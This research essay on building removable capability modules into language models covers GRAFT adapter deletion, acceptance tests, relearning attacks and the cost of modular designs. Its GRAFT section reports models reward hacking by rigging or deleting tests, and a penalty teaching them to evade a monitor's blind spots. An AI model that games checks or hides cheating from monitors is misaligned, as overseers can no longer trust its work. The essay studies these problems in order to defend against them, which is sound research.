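| Answer | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Both | Forget, with its gradient doubled |
| The monitor doesn't flag it | Both | Both |
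| It comes from an anchor task | Retain | Retain |

An anchor task usually resembles the main task but offers no way to cheat. It trains the model in the configuration customers will use. When training ends, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Flagged answers keep their full reward, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating from the monitor. Doubling the gradient serves the same purpose. Without it, a flagged answer would change only half as many weights as an unflagged one, which would act as a mild penalty.

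The algorithm also needs a change in how it compares answers. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer with reward r gets an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of unflagged answers) / (standard deviation of all rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest solution each earn 1, and a failed attempt earns 0. The mean of all four is 0.75, which would put the honest solution 0.25 above the mean and the failure 0.75 below it. The retain adapter learns only from those two, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. The mean of the unflagged answers is 0.5, which balances them.

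The team found that LoRA adapters separated the two behaviours less well than extra hidden units. LoRA adds both corrections to the same matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each correction could be any matrix, training on an unflagged answer would change both identically. The team suspects that a weaker version of this effect makes real LoRA adapters too alike.

### Cheating at an arithmetic game

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a game that Khalifa and colleagues designed. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, then submit a solution and the function that tests it. It can cheat by making the test always pass, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the first of these cheats.

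| Model | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Trained with two adapters but no routing, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped rewriting the test and deleted the number check instead. Its developer would have seen no flagged answers and might have concluded that it never cheated. The GRAFT model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the game where cheating was impossible.

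The deletion also removed cheating that had spread to other tasks. On a set of programming problems, the complete GRAFT model cheated in 39.6% of its answers, mostly by writing the expected results into its code, a method the arithmetic game doesn't allow. After deletion, it cheated in 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%.

Undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT's training, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the detected kind. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether deletion can remove behaviour that the monitor misses. When only half the prompts allowed cheating, a much simpler method did as well as GRAFT. In that method, the developer tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards.

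### Six small environments and a larger model

The experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are a better test of blind spots. In one of six environments, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor did not detect "indeed", and when trained with a penalty, the model learned to say that word constantly.

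Across the six environments, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with any other method tested, and they still did better than the starting model at the intended tasks. The anchor examples here came from the same environment, with only the retain adapter on and a penalty for flagged answers. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments. GRAFT models also cheated less than models trained with the penalty method when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheats it could recognise.

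GRAFT, however, often did worse than a penalty on the intended task, perhaps because the forget adapter had learned some useful skills too. When the team swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect in an addition task, the model cheated about 60% of the time. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated so consistently that it produced no honest answers to learn from. GRAFT can therefore maintain the separation when a monitor has systematic blind spots, but this depends on whether the detected examples resemble the missed ones.

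It is also unclear how much of this is absorption. In exploratory runs, the team didn't find the clear difference in gradient size that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. Half of the training examples were coding sessions in which a model had cheated, and the team labelled one in five of those. It then tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the filtered model. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT's advantage was much less clear. The team trained each model only once and chose the labelled examples at random.

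### Removing a behaviour and removing knowledge

GRAFT shows that a developer can remove a behaviour that a model learns during post-training, but it doesn't show that knowledge from pretraining stays removable. The base models had no removable modules, and GRAFT froze all their weights, so the training couldn't have damaged such a module even if they'd had one.

The 32B result also shows that GRAFT removes a tendency without removing the underlying ability. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks when told to, and the GRAFT model still contains all of its weights, so anyone who switched off the retain adapter would restore the ability to cheat. This makes GRAFT acceptable for a habit the developer wants to discourage but useless for virology, where the ability itself is the hazard.

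GRAFT suggests a way to protect a pretrained module. Its model, Qwen3-8B, learned a new game with every original weight frozen, whereas Morrison and colleagues had to unfreeze theirs. The two results are compatible because Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions and had practised the game before reinforcement learning began. A model that has only been pretrained has much more to learn, so adapters alone may not be enough.

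### A procedure for post-training

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for a model with removable modules. The evidence so far supports roughly this one:

1. Save the pretrained model and record its ablation matrix and a relearning test as a reference. A developer who will release only the public version can delete the hazardous modules now, so that the core never has a chance to rely on them.
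2. Write the general training examples with the hazardous modules off, or use a teacher trained on filtered data. Label the examples by domain and keep virology out of the core's share.
3. Teach general behaviour with the modules frozen and mostly off. Start with adapters made of extra hidden units and leave the original core frozen. Unfreeze the embeddings and output layer if the model needs new tokens, and the attention weights only if reinforcement learning makes no progress. Switching on a random module for a minority of examples, as GRAM does in pretraining, should help the core keep working alongside it.
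4. In reinforcement learning, turn the hazardous modules off whenever the answers will update the core or its adapters. The model learns from its own answers, so an active virology module could supply the core with virology text.
5. Train on virology examples for the vetted laboratory last, with the module on and everything else frozen. The module can then adjust to the finished core, and the public version stays exactly as it was.
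6. Repeat the ablations and the relearning test after supervised fine-tuning, at intervals during reinforcement learning, and after any averaging of weights. Post-training can shift the loss on all kinds of text, so compare the change on virology with the change on neighbouring subjects. If the core has become better at virology, go back to the last good checkpoint and fix the training data, because unlearning at this point would probably only suppress the knowledge.

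## Testing whether the capability has gone

After removing a module, a developer has to decide whether the remaining model is fit to release. A low score on virology questions isn't enough to show that the capability is gone, because suppressing it also lowers the score. A sensible acceptance test has five steps, and the developer should set the limits for each before seeing any results.

| Step | What the developer measures | Reasons to reject the model |
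|---|---|---|
| 1 | The removed domain, its nearest useful neighbours and general ability | Virology exceeds a fixed hazard limit, or immunology has suffered |
| 2 | The same scores in a model that never saw the hazardous text | The ablated model is clearly better at virology |
| 3 | Relearning with several amounts of text | Virology returns faster than in the model that never saw it |
| 4 | Steps 1 to 3 for every capability profile that customers will get | Any one combination of modules fails |
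| 5 | All of the above after each later stage of training | Any result has moved past its limit |

### What the scores can hide

The tests in step 1 need separate questions for each kind of ability. O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU, a broad academic exam, in this way. They used 53 of its 57 subjects, none of them biological, to measure general ability, and school and college biology to measure harmless related knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap too much with the hazard test. School biology is only loosely related to advanced virology, so a developer should add questions on immunology and vaccine design.

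Ordinary words dominate a model's average loss on a virology paper, so it helps to score only the words that require specialist knowledge. Marosi and Antal (2026) did this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using a seven-billion-parameter model trained on text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. The model correctly predicted 52% of the tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same general loss.

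Both models also wrote 212 short functions. The filtered model's code compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. So the filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's accuracy at predicting Rust, but only two-fifths of its success at a practical task. The difference could be reversed in a hazardous domain, where a model that predicts papers badly might still help somebody with the one step they are stuck on. Finding out would require practical tasks graded by specialists.

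Multiple-choice exams can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology text also often raised their hazard scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. If such a score rises slightly after post-training, a developer should test the model on questions without answer options before concluding that the knowledge has returned.

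### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Training a filtered model at full size just for comparison would require a second complete run. The practical alternative is to train pairs of smaller models and extrapolate.

Marosi and Antal's work gives some reason to trust extrapolation from smaller models to larger ones. They left every token in the training text but dropped some or all of a skill's tokens from the loss, so the model read those tokens without being trained to predict them. They then measured how much further the general loss had to fall before the skill reached a set level. Using models with 60 million to one billion parameters, they predicted this delay for six skills in seven-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats.

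The skills were narrow, such as closing brackets and naming capital cities. Virology is much harder to delimit, so a developer should also train a filtered model at the largest size its budget allows. The developer should compare this model with the core at the same general loss, because otherwise a core that is weaker at everything could pass the test.

### Choosing the relearning budgets

Two models with the same score on a skill can differ greatly in how easily they learn it. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never been trained to respond to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, for instance through unlearning. Starting from the same score, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to learn it. The gap was smaller for one grammatical skill in web text, where unlearning had not lowered the score as far.

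A score near zero doesn't guarantee that the capability has gone, either. In a model of chemical formulas written as text, the team withheld the symbol that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, but two training steps with the withheld material raised it to 0.36. Across 207 relearning runs that began near the lowest possible score, the starting score correctly predicted which of two runs would need less text only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer therefore still needs to run the relearning test even when the first scores look good.

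The easiest version of the test is to continue ordinary training, which requires no hazardous text. Chess models that had unlearned how to respond to check regained most of that ability within 12 steps of this training, although none of those steps trained them on check positions. Models that had never learned it barely changed. If a model's virology capability returns during training on harmless text, the developer can reject the model without further testing.

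Tests with hazardous text should vary widely in how much text they use. The GRAM tests on dual-use domains used about half a million tokens per domain, the SGTM tests ran to about 92 million, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million. That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a lack of computing power would stop very few attackers who had the text.

Good training text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A developer could test attacks that use 0.5, 5, 50 and 300 million tokens, and compare the results at every amount with those of a filtered model. It should record the attacker's best result at each amount, as Roland and colleagues did by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the removed domain. A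 stronger attack might still do better.

The attack text should also cover the whole domain. Marosi and Antal took a chess model whose training data contained no checks and trained it on about 3,000 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block with another piece. The model's probability of a legal reply rose from 0.57 to 0.90 for other knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on papers about one family of viruses could look resistant on questions about another.

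In a relearning test, new learning can look like recovery, an objection Feng and colleagues raised to tests of unlearning. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments suggest a control, which is to train models on a false rule as well. They made theirs by consistently swapping the labels of the moves. Models trained from scratch learned the false rule as easily as the true one. Models that had already trained on everything except replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the false rule as the true one, so they had already learned something about the true rule from the rest of the chess data.

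A developer could likewise mix invented facts into the attack text. If the model learns real virology no faster than invented virology, it is learning the real material from scratch. If the ablated model learns real virology much faster than invented virology but the filtered model does not, the deletion left some of that knowledge in the model.

### Trying to make relearning harder

Removal can normally do no better than match a filtered model, but some researchers want a model that resists fine-tuning better than a filtered one does. In September, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. GSU is meant to weaken the gradients that an attacker's training would depend on.

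In many current models, each hidden unit in an MLP has a gate, which multiplies the unit's signal by SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the gate's input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient passing through the gate by the slope of this function, which is 0.5 when u is 0 and about −0.05 when u is −4. A gate with a very negative input therefore passes on very little of the gradient, and the weights that feed it change slowly during training.

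GSU first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden domain, to find the gates whose inputs rise most. It then returns to the original model and trains it with an extra penalty on those gates:

seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²

Here τ is a negative threshold, such as −4. The penalty pushes the gates' inputs below τ on forbidden text. Two other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve general ability.

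Li and colleagues tested two situations. In the first, the model already had hazardous knowledge, and the scores are its accuracy on WMDP questions after 125 steps of attack. In the second, the model had never learned certain facts about fictional authors, which is closer to the situation of a core without its module. The score here is the largest share of the answers that an attack recovered while the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. The table covers only tests in which the attacker and defender used different text.

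| Test and model | No defence | Best other method | GSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B | 65.4% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 43.8% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Fictional authors, Llama 1B | 50.1% | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| Fictional authors, Llama 8B | 53.7% | 44.6% | 86.2% |
| Fictional authors, Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.4% |

On biology, GSU was less than a point better than RMU, an older method that longer attacks are known to undo. With fictional authors, it gave the two largest models no useful protection when the attacker used different text from the defender. On Llama 8B it cut the score to 2.6% when both used the same text, but a defender can't count on the attacker doing so. The score of 86.2% doesn't mean that GSU made matters worse, because the measure ignores attacks that damage the model too much, and the undefended model may have reached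 that level of damage sooner. After five rounds of attack on the same model, the score was slightly lower with GSU than with no defence.

The attacks were also short. The WMDP attack used at most 1.2 million tokens, about one 250th of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Each result comes from a single run. In a two-billion-parameter model, GSU lowered the average slope of the selected gates from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten rounds of attack brought it back to 0.37. Fine-tuning on economics did not remove the protection, and the sealed models learned economics almost as well as unsealed ones. But the evidence so far suggests GSU delays relearning only slightly, so a developer shouldn't rely on it in place of removal.

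### Passing a relative test and failing an absolute one

A compute ratio and a comparison with a filtered model are both relative measures. But the danger a model poses depends on what it can still do after its virology module is removed, regardless of how much more it could do with the module.

Suppose specialists write 200 practical virology tasks and decide that a model able to complete 60 of them would be too dangerous for the public. The developer also requires the removal to eliminate at least half of the ordinary model's score. In this invented example, it tests two generations of its model:

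| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the ordinary model | 80 | 170 |
| Tasks completed by a model that never saw virology text | 38 | 66 |
| Tasks completed after removing the module | 40 | 68 |
| Share of the ordinary score that remains | 50% | 40% |
| Result of the relative test | Pass | Pass |
| Result against the limit of 60 tasks | Pass | Fail |

The larger model passes the relative test by a greater margin but exceeds the hazard limit. Better separation would not fix this, because even perfect removal would leave a score of 66. The developer would have to widen the module, losing more harmless biology, or also restrict access to the core.

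Relearning shows a similar pattern. Marosi and Antal found that as models trained without a skill improve in general, they fall further behind ordinary models on that skill but need less text to learn it. They withheld the capitals of countries from a seven-billion-parameter model and restored them at several points in its training. Starting from the last three points, the model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the training that a new model would have needed to learn them.

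Rathi and Radford's filtered models fit both trends. Filtering worked better on larger models, but fine-tuning on less than 0.2% as many tokens as in pretraining restored the missing medical knowledge. That share was smaller for larger models. The larger GRAM models seemed to resist relearning better, but the attack on them was weaker relative to their training.

A developer can't count one model generation's pass as a pass for the next. It should also set an absolute limit for the relearning test, such as the model completing no more than 60 tasks after fine-tuning on 50 million tokens.

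### Hazardous text in the prompt

Removal changes the weights, but a model also uses whatever it reads. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that this undermines even perfect unlearning. They give the example of a model that knows a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can remove the tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and x is a question about tigers, then

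M(x) ≈ M′(definition + x)

The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous text, largely prevented this. But no defence they tested, including filtering and Circuit Breaking together, withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to have the same weakness as filtered ones.

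The test was easy because the team wrote questions that anyone with the abstract could answer. It shows that a filtered model can read a hazardous passage, but not that the model could use many papers to guide a long project.

With a search tool, the model can find hazardous passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little in this case, since a person could use the same tool directly. That is fair when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the system reads hundreds of papers and combines them. The acceptance test should therefore include one run with hazardous passages in the prompt and another with every tool customers will have.

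A developer that runs the model itself can also benefit from this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only, which would give a vetted laboratory some of the missing knowledge without the developer needing a second model.

### Working out what is missing

Even without the text, a capable model may be able to infer the missing knowledge from what it still knows. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six ways this could happen. A model might link several facts in a chain, apply a general rule to a particular case, use another name for the same thing, combine several conditions, rule out the alternatives, or reason backwards from an outcome that did not occur. A developer can use this list as a checklist and write test questions of each type for a sample of the removed facts.

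Marosi and Antal's chess models show how well a model can handle situations missing from its training data. The team trained some models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. When ranking the legal replies, these models put the human player's move first in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all games.

The models trained on only some of the games were much worse at recognising which replies to check were legal. They were tested on pairs of positions in which the same two moves were available but a different one was legal in each. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93 to 97% for models trained on all games. A model that ignored the board would never get both right, because it would prefer the same move each time. The models had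 therefore learned a good part of how to respond to check from positions that didn't involve it, and the larger ones had learned more.

Much of this came from closely related material. Even when a player is not in check, some moves are illegal because they would expose the king. When the team also withheld positions with such moves from training, the contribution from the rest of the data fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they withheld other positions at random. Making the removable module cover more related material should likewise make the capability harder to re-derive, but removing the module would then also remove more useful knowledge.

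Chess is an unusually favourable case for inference because a few rules determine every legal move. Many details in virology depend on experiments whose results cannot be inferred from textbook biology. However, the chess models chose each move without written reasoning, so a model that reasons at length could probably infer more than they did. Offensive cybersecurity is closer to chess, since a model that understands how programs work can find many flaws by reasoning about the code.

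### What removal is worth if knowledge can return

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need filters on prompts and answers even after perfect unlearning, and they doubt that unlearning can be the main way to control what a model does. Removal seems to add little if the filters work, and a user can supply the missing knowledge if they fail.

Roland and colleagues reply that the developer can watch for the missing text in prompts. They add that supplying it takes computing power, since the model may have to read millions of tokens about virology. If the knowledge were in the weights, a single well-worded question could be enough to get it. O'Brien and colleagues take a similar position and treat filtering as one of several layers of defence.

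The case for removal is stronger when the developer runs the model and the hazard depends on experimental detail. An attacker then has to find the right papers and get them past the filters, and a filter can probably recognise a long virology protocol more easily than a disguised question. The case is weaker for published weights, because an attacker who has the text can fine-tune the model as well as supply documents. The attacker still has to collect the text, but Marosi and Antal's results suggest that each better generation of models will need less of it.

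## Deciding whether removability is worth its cost

Building removable modules adds to the cost of a training run. A developer gets that money back only if it later has to remove a capability or wants to sell versions with different capabilities. Hardware companies have long faced a similar choice, because a modular machine takes more effort to design but is easier to change. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School worked out how to value the ability to change a design later in their book *Design Rules, Volume 1: The Power of Modularity* (2000).

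### IBM's System/360

Around 1960, computer makers had to design each new system from scratch, and supporting customers' older programs was becoming extremely difficult, according to a book excerpt in *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (Harvard Gazette, 2000). IBM's solution was System/360, the first modular family of computers. All its processors could run the same programs, so customers could buy a faster one without rewriting their software.

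IBM first had to settle the decisions that every module must obey, which Baldwin and Clark call design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes visible modules, which embody these rules, from hidden modules, which designers can change without affecting other modules. In a model built for removal, the core is visible because every hazardous module reads its signals, while the hazardous modules themselves should be hidden.

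The design rules also let other companies attach their own devices to IBM's machines without permission. In *Design rules: past and future* (2023), a retrospective on the book, Baldwin writes that more than 200 new firms had entered the industry by 1980, and that 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. IBM's design therefore created a lot of value for other companies. Baldwin also concedes that the book relied on a single case to claim that System/360 broke up the industry.

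### Six ways to change a modular design

Baldwin and Clark describe changes to a design using six "operators". Most of the examples here are from Gamba and Fusari's *Valuing modularity as a real option* (2009).

| Operator | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides an interconnected design into modules | A bank separates its retail and business divisions |
| Substitution | Replaces a module with a better one | A new graphics card goes into a computer |
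| Augmenting | Adds a module | A power company adds a second unit to a plant |
| Excluding | Starts with a small system that has room for additions | The plant opens with one unit |
| Inversion | Moves a function that several modules share into a single module above them | Two merged car makers share one production line for a common part |
| Porting | Makes a module work in other systems | Apple makes the iPod work with Windows |

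Of the six modular design operators, excluding is the closest to capability removal. Gamba and Fusari point out that splitting and substitution work on any design, while excluding and the other three need a design that is already modular. Developers run into this problem when they use post-hoc unlearning to remove virology from a model that was never split into modules.

A designer who excludes a part has to plan for it anyway. The power company must design the whole site, including the connection to the grid, before it builds the first unit. Gamba and Fusari give the value of excluding, at the time of the decision, as

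max(W − C_W − C_s + F, 0)

Here W is the value of the small system, C_W is the cost of building it, C_s is the cost of the design rules for the complete system, and F is the value of being able to add the missing part later. For a language model, W would be the value of the public version and F the value of being able to offer virology to vetted laboratories. C_s would include the extra training and engineering needed to keep virology separate from the public version.

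The comparison fails for GRAM because the developer pays earlier. The power company doesn't pay for the second unit until it decides to build it, which saves a lot of money if electricity prices fall. With GRAM, the developer trains the virology module in the same run as the core, so it has already paid for the module when it decides who may use it. LoRA adapters and FlexOlmo's experts are closer to the power plant because a developer can train them later.

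### A module as an option

In finance, an option is the right to do something later without having to do it. Its owner can benefit from a good outcome and walk away from a bad one. Baldwin and Clark apply this idea to substitution. Designers try several new versions of a module, adopt the best one if it beats the existing module, and otherwise keep what they have. The net option value (NOV) of a module is

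NOV = max over k of [σ · √n · Q(k) − C(n) · k − Z]

The terms are:

- k is the number of new versions the designers try.
- σ is the module's technical potential, which measures how widely the results of those trials vary.
- n is the module's size, counted in design decisions.
- Q(k) is the expected result of the best of k trials, in standard units, with zero for keeping the old module. It is about 0.40 for one trial, 0.68 for two, 0.89 for three and 1.05 for four.
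- C(n) is the cost of one trial.
- Z is the visibility cost, the expense of changing other modules that depend on this one.

Suppose σ√n is 10, each trial costs 2 and Z is 1. One trial is worth 4.0 − 2 − 1 = 1.0. Two are worth 1.8, three 1.9 and four 1.5, so the designers should run three. Clark and Baldwin value the whole system by adding up the modules' values and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture, and the investment is justified if the result is positive.

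In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one. Part of the gain comes from being able to accept or reject each module separately. If the total variation stays the same, splitting a system into m equal modules multiplies its value by √m. With 25 modules, that factor is 5. Running 25 trials of each module multiplies the value by a further 1.97 / 0.40, for a total gain of about 25 times before costs.

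*The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) applied the same theory to Parnas's index program, and the results agreed with his conclusions. This gives the theory some support, but the program was very small and the better design for it was already well known.

The theory has been much harder to use on real products. Baldwin recalls that practitioners kept asking her where to get σ, and that she had no answer. A trader can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no market price. The figure of 25 is therefore best read as an illustration of how the value can grow.

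### Limiting a loss

The option to replace a module is worth more when the outcomes vary more, because designers can keep the successes and discard the failures. A developer who removes a model's virology capability avoids a loss rather than gaining a better module, so the benefit can't exceed the size of that loss. Removability is therefore more like insurance, with the extra training cost as the premium.

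*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists three purposes of modular design, which are making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and accommodating future uncertainty. GRAM mainly serves the third. Its core and modules train together in one run, so the developer gets little of the parallel work that made modular computers attractive.

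Removal is also harder to judge than substitution. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) gives as one condition for option value that people can rank the outcomes afterwards. Two graphics cards are easy to compare, but checking whether a capability is gone requires relearning tests and practical tasks, and may still leave doubt.

### When the insurance pays

Suppose an ordinary training run takes 100 units of compute and removability adds 6, which is about the size of the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues measured for SGTM. Without removability, a developer that has to remove the model's virology capability must filter the data and train again, using another 100 units. If p is the chance of this happening during the model's life, removability saves 100p units on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 6%.

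If removal works only half the time, the developer still has to retrain the other half, so the average saving falls to 50p and the threshold rises to 12%.

A more realistic calculation includes three other costs. Retraining a large model takes time, and meanwhile the developer must either withdraw the model from some customers or keep selling one it considers too dangerous. Engineers have to build and maintain the modular training software. Serving the model may also cost more, although Roland and colleagues report that GRAM adds at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers. Removability then pays when

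p > (T + E + S) / (q · (R + D))

where T, E and S are the extra costs of training, engineering and serving, q is the chance that removal works, R is the cost of retraining and D is the cost of the delay. Let T be 6, E be 5, S be 3, q be 0.5, R be 100 and D be 40. The threshold is 14 / (0.5 × 140), or 20%. The table shows how it moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
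|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 6 | 16% | 29% |
| Engineering | 5 | 16% | 27% |
| Extra serving cost | 3 | 18% | 24% |
| Cost of delay | 40 | 23% | 16% |
| Cost of retraining | 100 | 31% | 12% |
| Chance that removal works | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |

The chance that removal works matters most in this table because it affects the whole benefit. A developer would therefore gain more from making removal reliable than from slightly reducing the training cost. The formula also holds only if testing catches every failed removal. If testing misses one, the developer releases a hazardous model believing it is safe, and the resulting harm could far exceed the cost of retraining.

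The assumption that the developer would otherwise have to retrain matters even more. If it could solve the problem with a classifier that cost 10 units and caused no delay, the threshold would be 14 / (0.5 × 10), or 280%. Since that is above 100%, removability could never be worth its cost. With these numbers, the same is true whenever the alternative costs less than 28 units. The insurance argument therefore depends on cases where a classifier isn't enough, such as when the developer plans to publish the weights or fears that somebody will steal them.

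One modular run can cover several hazards, which lowers the threshold for building in removability. If each of four domains has an independent 5% chance of needing removal, the chance that at least one will need it is about 19%. With six domains, it is about 26%.

The calculation so far also covers only the developer's own costs. Suppose removal, when it works, would prevent an expected 1,000 units of harm to other people that the developer's alternatives would not. Adding this to the benefit lowers the threshold from 20% to about 2.5%. The public may therefore have good reason to want removability when the developer doesn't, though nobody can estimate the harm precisely.

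The chance of needing removal, p, is about as hard to estimate as Baldwin and Clark's σ, because developers have little history to go on. But a break-even calculation requires less information than a full valuation, since the developer only has to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. A developer who thinks p is between 30 and 60% doesn't need a better estimate if the threshold is outside that range.

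### Selling several versions

A developer with two kinds of customer already knows it needs two capability profiles, so the chance of needing removal is 100%. It can train a filtered model for each profile, train one modular model, or put one ordinary model behind classifiers.

The next table uses the invented costs above and an assumed cost of 8 units for classifiers over the model's life. It leaves out the ordinary cost of serving customers.

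| Profiles | One filtered run each | One modular run | One model behind classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 114 | 108 |
| 2 | 200 | 114 | 108 |
| 5 | 500 | 114 | 108 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 114 | 108 |

Filtering is cheapest for a single profile, but a modular run costs much less for two or more. The advantage with 16 profiles is mostly theoretical, because few developers would find customers for all of them. The modular figures also don't include the cost of testing each profile.

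Separate models also cost more to serve. Each one needs its own hardware, which sits idle when few customers use that model, whereas all customers can share the core of a modular model.

Classifiers and modules require about the same resources here, so the choice depends on whether the developer values easy updates more than protection against jailbreaks.

A cautious developer would probably keep its classifiers even after adding removable modules, because the core can still use hazardous text from a prompt. The modular model would then require 122 units instead of 108, and the developer has to decide whether the added protection is worth the extra 14.

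### Boundaries drawn too early

The most serious objection to removable modules is that the developer must choose the boundaries before training, when it knows least about what it will need to remove. A hazard that appears a year later may be spread across two modules and the core. The developer will then have to retrain despite having accepted the drawbacks of removable modules.

Intel had a similar experience with its Itanium chip. According to a newspaper account quoted in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), the engineers divided the chip into modules and designed them separately. When they first put the modules together, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, changes that sped up slow signals in one module disrupted others, and a single change could create work for several hundred people.

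Ethiraj and Levinthal used simulations to test whether it is worse to have too many modules or too few. Each simulated company had 30 yes-or-no decisions, which really belonged in five modules of six. The value of a decision depended on other decisions in its module and sometimes on a decision in another module. The designers didn't know this structure and divided the decisions into anything from one module to 30. In every period, each module changed one of its decisions and kept the change if its own performance improved, even if the company as a whole did worse.

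After 100 periods, designs with the correct five modules scored 0.680 on average. Designs with one large module scored 0.663 and were still improving slowly, reaching 0.685 by period 1,000. Scores for designs with 30 modules fluctuated between about 0.565 and 0.575, because each change kept disrupting the others. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, so small errors in the number of modules did little harm.

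The researchers then let companies copy better modules from one another as well. The correct design reached a final score of 0.718. Each missing module lowered the score by an average of 0.0059, and each extra one lowered it by 0.0075. These penalties are fairly close, but a designer in this simulation could have up to 25 modules too many and at most four too few. Too many modules did less harm than too few only when companies copied modules without trying changes of their own. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should lean towards fewer modules.

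This is sensible general advice, but the simulation is a poor model of GRAM. The simulated modules fail because each one is optimized for its own score without regard to the rest. GRAM's core and modules train on the same prediction error, and each update accounts for every active part. Going from four modules to 20 also did little harm in the children's-story experiment. The warning applies better to experts trained separately by different owners, or to a module retrained after the rest of the model is finished.

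Developers can also use earlier models to learn where to put the boundaries in the next one. Baldwin notes that designers can't trace dependencies in a system that has neither a detailed design nor a working prototype. A company that trains a new model every few months can study the previous one to map which abilities depend on which and see where deletions do unexpected damage. It might also add a missing module later, as REX does, though separation added this way seems weaker.

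### Joint learning and complexity

A model with removable modules also loses some of the benefit of learning everything together. On general text, GRAM did only slightly worse than filtering, but a leading developer may be reluctant to accept even a small drop in its best model's performance.

Engineers debated this tradeoff long before language models. Baldwin found that throughout the history of computers, some designers wanted modules so that they could make changes later, while others wanted to integrate everything for better performance. According to earlier work on product design cited by Ethiraj and Levinthal, modularity is the better choice when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Competition between AI companies rewards flexibility and rapid innovation as well as overall performance.

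A developer can reduce this loss by raising GRAM's auxiliary spread, and also by limiting modules to a few domains where the hazard is serious.

Complexity may be a bigger obstacle than the loss of performance. Any engineer who changes the training software, the data or the post-training would have to check that the separation still holds.

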